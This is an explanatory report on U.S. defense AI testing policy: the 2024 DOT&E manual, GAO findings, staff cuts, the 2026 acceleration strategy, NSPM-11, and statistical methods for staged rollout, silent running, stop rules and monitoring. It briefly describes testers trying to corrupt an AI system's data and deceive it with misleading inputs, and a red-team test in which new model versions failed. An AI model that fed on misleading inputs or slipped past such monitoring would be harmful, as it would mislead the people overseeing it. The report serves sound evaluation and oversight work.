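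Cooperative users do not behave like an enemy, so testers simulate one. The manual requires them to try to corrupt an AI system's data, deceive the system with misleading inputs and extract information from it. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, says safety, security, cost and logistics limit how much of this can happen on a live range, and it wants better simulations to supplement live tests.

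### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, and addresses several weaknesses of pilots. Developers may use one set of data to train a model, a second to tune it and a third, which they share with testers, to measure what it has learned. Testers must keep another set that the developers never see, so a vendor cannot tune its product to the test. This set must include realistic military scenarios, faulty inputs and examples unlike the training data, so a good score gives some evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions.

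Under the manual, testers must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, recognize unexpected behavior and react before it affects the mission. Such a test of Maven might have revealed that some staff expected the software to flag outdated records.

Testing is supposed to continue after fielding. Program managers must decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test, and testers must help detect changes in the data a system receives. They must also support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

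The manual concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The department intended to add both once methods for testing them had matured, which was a defensible reason to wait. But the omission is now a very large gap, because generative AI has since spread through the department faster than any other kind of AI. The 2024 text does not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil or any language model inside Maven.

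In 2025 the Department of Defense also published a guide to developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. GAO points out that programs generally do not have to follow testing guidance, whereas policies are binding.

GAO's 2025 review assessed testing policies for weapons in general against four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. Policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Policies for major weapons and for the *middle tier of acquisition*, a faster route that includes rapid prototyping, mostly did not, although these two routes account for most of the spending. GAO also examined eight weapon programs and found no evidence that they followed the practices.

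Testing a system only after it has been designed suits AI especially badly. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that programs historically received test findings only after the final report was signed. If a vendor updates its model every few months, that report may describe a version no longer in use. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Department of Defense accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had finished its draft, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements.

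### A smaller testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing across the armed forces. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop every function that the law does not require and to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, a defense official told DefenseScoop. The order also ended most of the office's contract support, between 100 and 200 people. Hegseth thought the office slowed deployment and expected the changes to save about $300 million a year.

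The office has since regained some of its positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorized civilian positions, including vacant ones, by department. They add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office therefore had about three programs per civilian position before the cut, almost six just after it and about four in January 2026. Part of the recovery comes from having fewer programs to oversee.

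GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to assess programs in fields they did not know. Staff told GAO that the loss of expertise increases the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. These employees have an interest in a larger office, but the staffing figures support their account.

DOT&E gives fast-track programs the least attention. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the armed services could choose the fast route to avoid some testing. An AI prototype that takes this route can reach troops without DOT&E reviewing its tests.

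### The 2026 acceleration policy

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI Acceleration Strategy built on the principle that "speed wins". The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to strikes. Each project's intended users were to carry out a first demonstration within six months.

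The strategy also requires officials to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

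The under secretary for research and engineering oversees both the office that writes the policy for developmental testing and the board that can waive it. The board cannot waive the law that requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major weapon programs. The 2026 defense authorization act also requires assessment teams, cybersecurity frameworks and isolated test environments for AI, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. But much of the AI testing manual is department policy, which the board could probably waive.

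Under the strategy, officials must report how quickly each project deploys AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Measures of mission effect could include harmful errors, but the strategy does not call for this.

The first demonstrations were due in July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the department missed this deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. This appears to be the only public account. It cannot be true of all seven projects, since GenAI.mil, one of the seven, already had more than a million users, but it may well be true of the combat projects. If so, the department has missed a chance to show that faster fielding produces working systems.

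In June the White House issued NSPM-11, which names "adoption" and "assurance" among its four pillars. It requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to test AI for security and function. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. This is partly fair, but NSPM-11 does make the National Security Agency's director and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for standard test methods, which were due within 120 days, by early October. White House officials review the methods before publication, so they may exist even if outsiders haven't seen them. Kane and Chaudhry also mistakenly attribute a one-month deadline for new models to NSPM-11. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

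One clause of NSPM-11 could keep a pilot's findings valid for longer. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If officials enforce this, they would know about material changes in advance and could retest the system before the changes take effect.

### Whether use teaches faster than testing

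The first argument for speed is that weapons acquisition has been slow. GAO found in 2025 that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapon programs. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States could overtake China through faster learning and "faster replacement of what does not work". Kane and Chaudhry criticize the policy but still consider many of the discarded barriers long overdue for removal. In Ukraine, each side may defeat the other's computer vision within a week, so a team that waits a year for a test report will be solving an outdated problem. The strategy says openly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

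Evidence from a pilot stops being reliable when the model changes. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that DOD was about to replace Claude in all of its classified work. Anything Central Command's staff had learned about Claude's mistakes during the Iran war would then describe a model they no longer used. A clean record for one model is weak evidence about the next unless the agency can show that the two fail in similar ways.

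Kane and Chaudhry add that a rushed evaluation can waste the time it saves. If nobody knows where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. It is also possible that they trust the model too much and never discover the failures.

People using an AI system learn about the errors they notice, but they learn little about a false statement in a fluent memo or a target that nobody revisits. The strategy promises "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", but failures can accelerate learning only if someone records them. GAO's 2026 review found that the department did not systematically record lessons from its AI purchases.

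Whether a test justifies delaying a new model depends on how serious the prevented errors would be. Suppose the new model saves staff one minute more per use than the old one, and they use it 100,000 times a day. Delaying it for a 28-day test would lose about 47,000 hours of staff time. If the model then stays in use for 180 days, and the test leads engineers to fix a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, testing prevents 18,000 errors. The delay is worthwhile if each error would take more than about 2.6 hours of staff time to put right, or do equivalent harm. The test would therefore be justified if the errors were wrongly listed targets, but not if they were misfiled emails.

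The calculation also counts only the difference between the new model and the old one. Staff who wait for an update still have the previous version, so a delay rarely deprives them of the whole benefit of AI. But if the vendor replaced the model after 60 days, the test would prevent only 6,000 errors, and each would have to waste almost eight hours to justify the delay. Slow tests are harder to justify when updates are frequent, which is a good reason to prepare automated tests that officials can rerun within days.

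Some checks fit easily into 30 days. Experts could check 3,000 answers from a new version in about 500 hours, as in the example from the British Copilot trial. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the department increased the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released four versions a year, checking every version this way would take 16,000 hours a year, or about eight full-time employees. But those employees would cover only one kind of use, and a sample of 3,000 answers cannot rule out failures rarer than about one in 1,000.

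To judge how far each side is right, the department could run identical tests on successive versions and record whether the same cases fail. If the results barely change over many updates, older evidence deserves considerable weight and the 30-day rule carries less risk. If a new version often fails where the old one succeeded, as happened in the medical red-team test of ChatGPT, each version needs its own trial. The department could also record who first discovered each serious failure and how long the repair took. The argument for learning through use is strong if users find most of these failures within days, but weak if auditors or journalists find them months later.

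Officials also have to decide how often to retest a model that has not changed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts have no consensus on this and recommends that the department study it. A new version, user group or data source would each be a better trigger for retesting than the calendar alone.

### The arithmetic of staged rollout

A staged rollout expands use in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. By the rule of three, n uses without a failure imply a failure rate below about 3/n. The next n uses could still bring up to about three failures, and a stage of 10n uses could bring up to about 30. The table applies this to a pilot of 5,000 uses with no failures. Its last column uses the simple Bayesian model for an observer with no prior knowledge of the tool.

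| Size of the next stage | Failures allowed by the 95% bound | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 uses | About 3 | 50% |
| 50,000 uses | About 30 | 9% |
| 17 million uses | About 10,200 | 0.03% |

Small stages limit the damage from failures but make the rollout longer. Suppose an agency wants 17 million uses without a failure before it opens a tool to everyone. It needs 12 stages if each is as large as all the earlier uses together, but only four if each is ten times that size. At one stage a month, the larger stages shorten the rollout from a year to four months, but they risk about 30 failures each instead of three. Thirty failures are a nuisance in a tool that formats documents, but even three would be too many in one that recommends targets, so stages with real consequences should begin only after other tests have lowered the bound on the failure rate.

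The agency should choose the offices for each stage at random, to avoid the site selection bias that affected Opower's early trials. If the model is updated during the rollout, much of the evidence gathered so far no longer applies, even though the number of users keeps growing.

Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. If people who lose a benefit usually take 90 days to appeal, a 30-day stage will show few appeals even if many decisions were wrong. The department gave GenAI.mil to about three million people at once, so it had no early stage to learn from. It could still release new models in stages by giving each one to a random 1% of users first.

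### Silent running and comparison groups

In *silent running*, an AI system processes real cases while people make all the decisions without seeing its output. The agency later compares the system's output with those decisions. This tests the system on real cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

Suppose a tool silently assesses 10,000 benefit claims and agrees with officials on 9,500. Experts then recheck the 500 disagreements and find the tool wrong in 300 cases and the officials wrong in 200. The tool's error rate is therefore at least 3%, but it could be higher because the tool and the officials may both have been wrong about some of the claims on which they agreed. If experts also recheck 300 of those claims at random and find no errors, the rule of three puts the share of shared errors below 1%, which is at most 95 of the 9,500. The tool's error rate is then between 3% and about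 4%.

Silent running cannot show how people will react once they see the output. An official who would have caught a mistake alone may accept it when a machine presents it as certain. A silent trial would have missed the overreliance on Maven's recommendations that was part of the Minab failure, because staff would not have seen the recommendations. The experts in such a trial might have caught the outdated record, but only if they checked it against a source other than the database that held it.

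A *comparison group* fills this gap. The agency gives the tool to some offices, chosen at random, and measures errors both there and in offices that continue without it. A staged rollout makes this easy because offices waiting for their turn can serve as the comparison group. The comparison also shows whether the tool makes results better or worse, which is what matters most to an agency whose staff already make mistakes.

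Comparison groups work best for detecting common errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, an agency needs about 3,800 independent cases in each group. To detect a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, it needs about 390,000. A trial in a few offices can therefore show that a tool increases common errors, but it will seldom include enough cases to show an increase in rare, severe ones.

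### Stop rules, monitoring and incident reports

A *stop rule*, set before a stage begins, specifies which results will pause or end it. Without one, managers who have announced a launch date may explain away each failure. Suppose an agency will tolerate minor errors in 1% of answers, and experts check a random 300 answers every week, which takes about 50 hours. At the tolerated rate, they would find three errors on average. If the agency pauses the tool whenever they find seven or more, it will pause an acceptable tool unnecessarily in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 3%, the agency will have about an 80% chance of pausing the tool in the first week. A single serious failure, such as the release of someone's medical file, should be enough to trigger a pause.

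A rule for when to stop using a tool is useful only if the agency can carry it out. Replacing Claude was expected to take months because so many systems depended on it. An agency can test its ability to stop by switching the tool off for a day during each stage of the rollout and checking whether work continues.

The same weekly sample can continue as monitoring after fielding. Software can also compare new inputs with those from the trial and warn staff when they differ, such as when a chatbot trialed on travel rules starts getting questions about discipline. This comparison is faster than counting errors because nobody has to know the right answers. It will miss failures where the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed, such as when a military building becomes a school.

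Incident reports can reveal failures that a random sample is too small to catch. Their counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how willing people are to report. If staff report 10% of failures one year and 40% the next, the number of reports will quadruple even if the number of failures stays the same. Agencies that punish offices for high counts will discourage reporting. Each report should therefore include the model version, the task and how someone noticed the problem, and the agency should publish the number of uses beside the number of incidents.

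NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting and recovering from both malfunctions and attacks. But its public text never uses the term again, so that text does not require anyone to report incidents. Its classified annex, or policies that follow from it, may require reporting.

### Why combat is harder to score than driving

Waymo's crash record covers more than 220 million driverless miles and shows what good monitoring after fielding can achieve. Serious crashes are hard to overlook, miles driven clearly measure use, the cars repeat similar trips every day, and human drivers in the same areas provide a comparison.

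Armed forces have few of these advantages. There is no agreed equivalent of the mile for a targeting system. Error rates per target, per strike and per hour of operation could each give a different impression, and the rate per target improves if commanders add many easy targets. Combat also comes in bursts, so a system may record almost no data for years and then handle 1,000 targets in a day.

The truth is often unavailable too. Investigators may not be able to visit a bombed site, and the explosion may have destroyed the evidence of what the site was. An enemy has reason to exaggerate civilian deaths or hide military losses. The force that carried out the strike has reason to delay its own findings, as the Pentagon has done with the Minab report. Cases where the system failed to detect a real target are even harder to count, because nobody may ever learn that the target was there.

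Evaluators have no ready comparison group, since a commander will not withhold a useful system from randomly chosen units under fire. Comparing one war with another confuses the effect of the software with differences in enemy, terrain and rules for using force. The opponent also adapts to the system, so a falling hit rate may reflect better jamming rather than worse software.

Units could preserve some of this information by recording it at the time. For every target, including those that commanders rejected, they could save the model version, the age of the intelligence, the system's recommendation and what the reviewer checked. Independent analysts could later investigate a random sample of these targets instead of only the strikes that reached the news.
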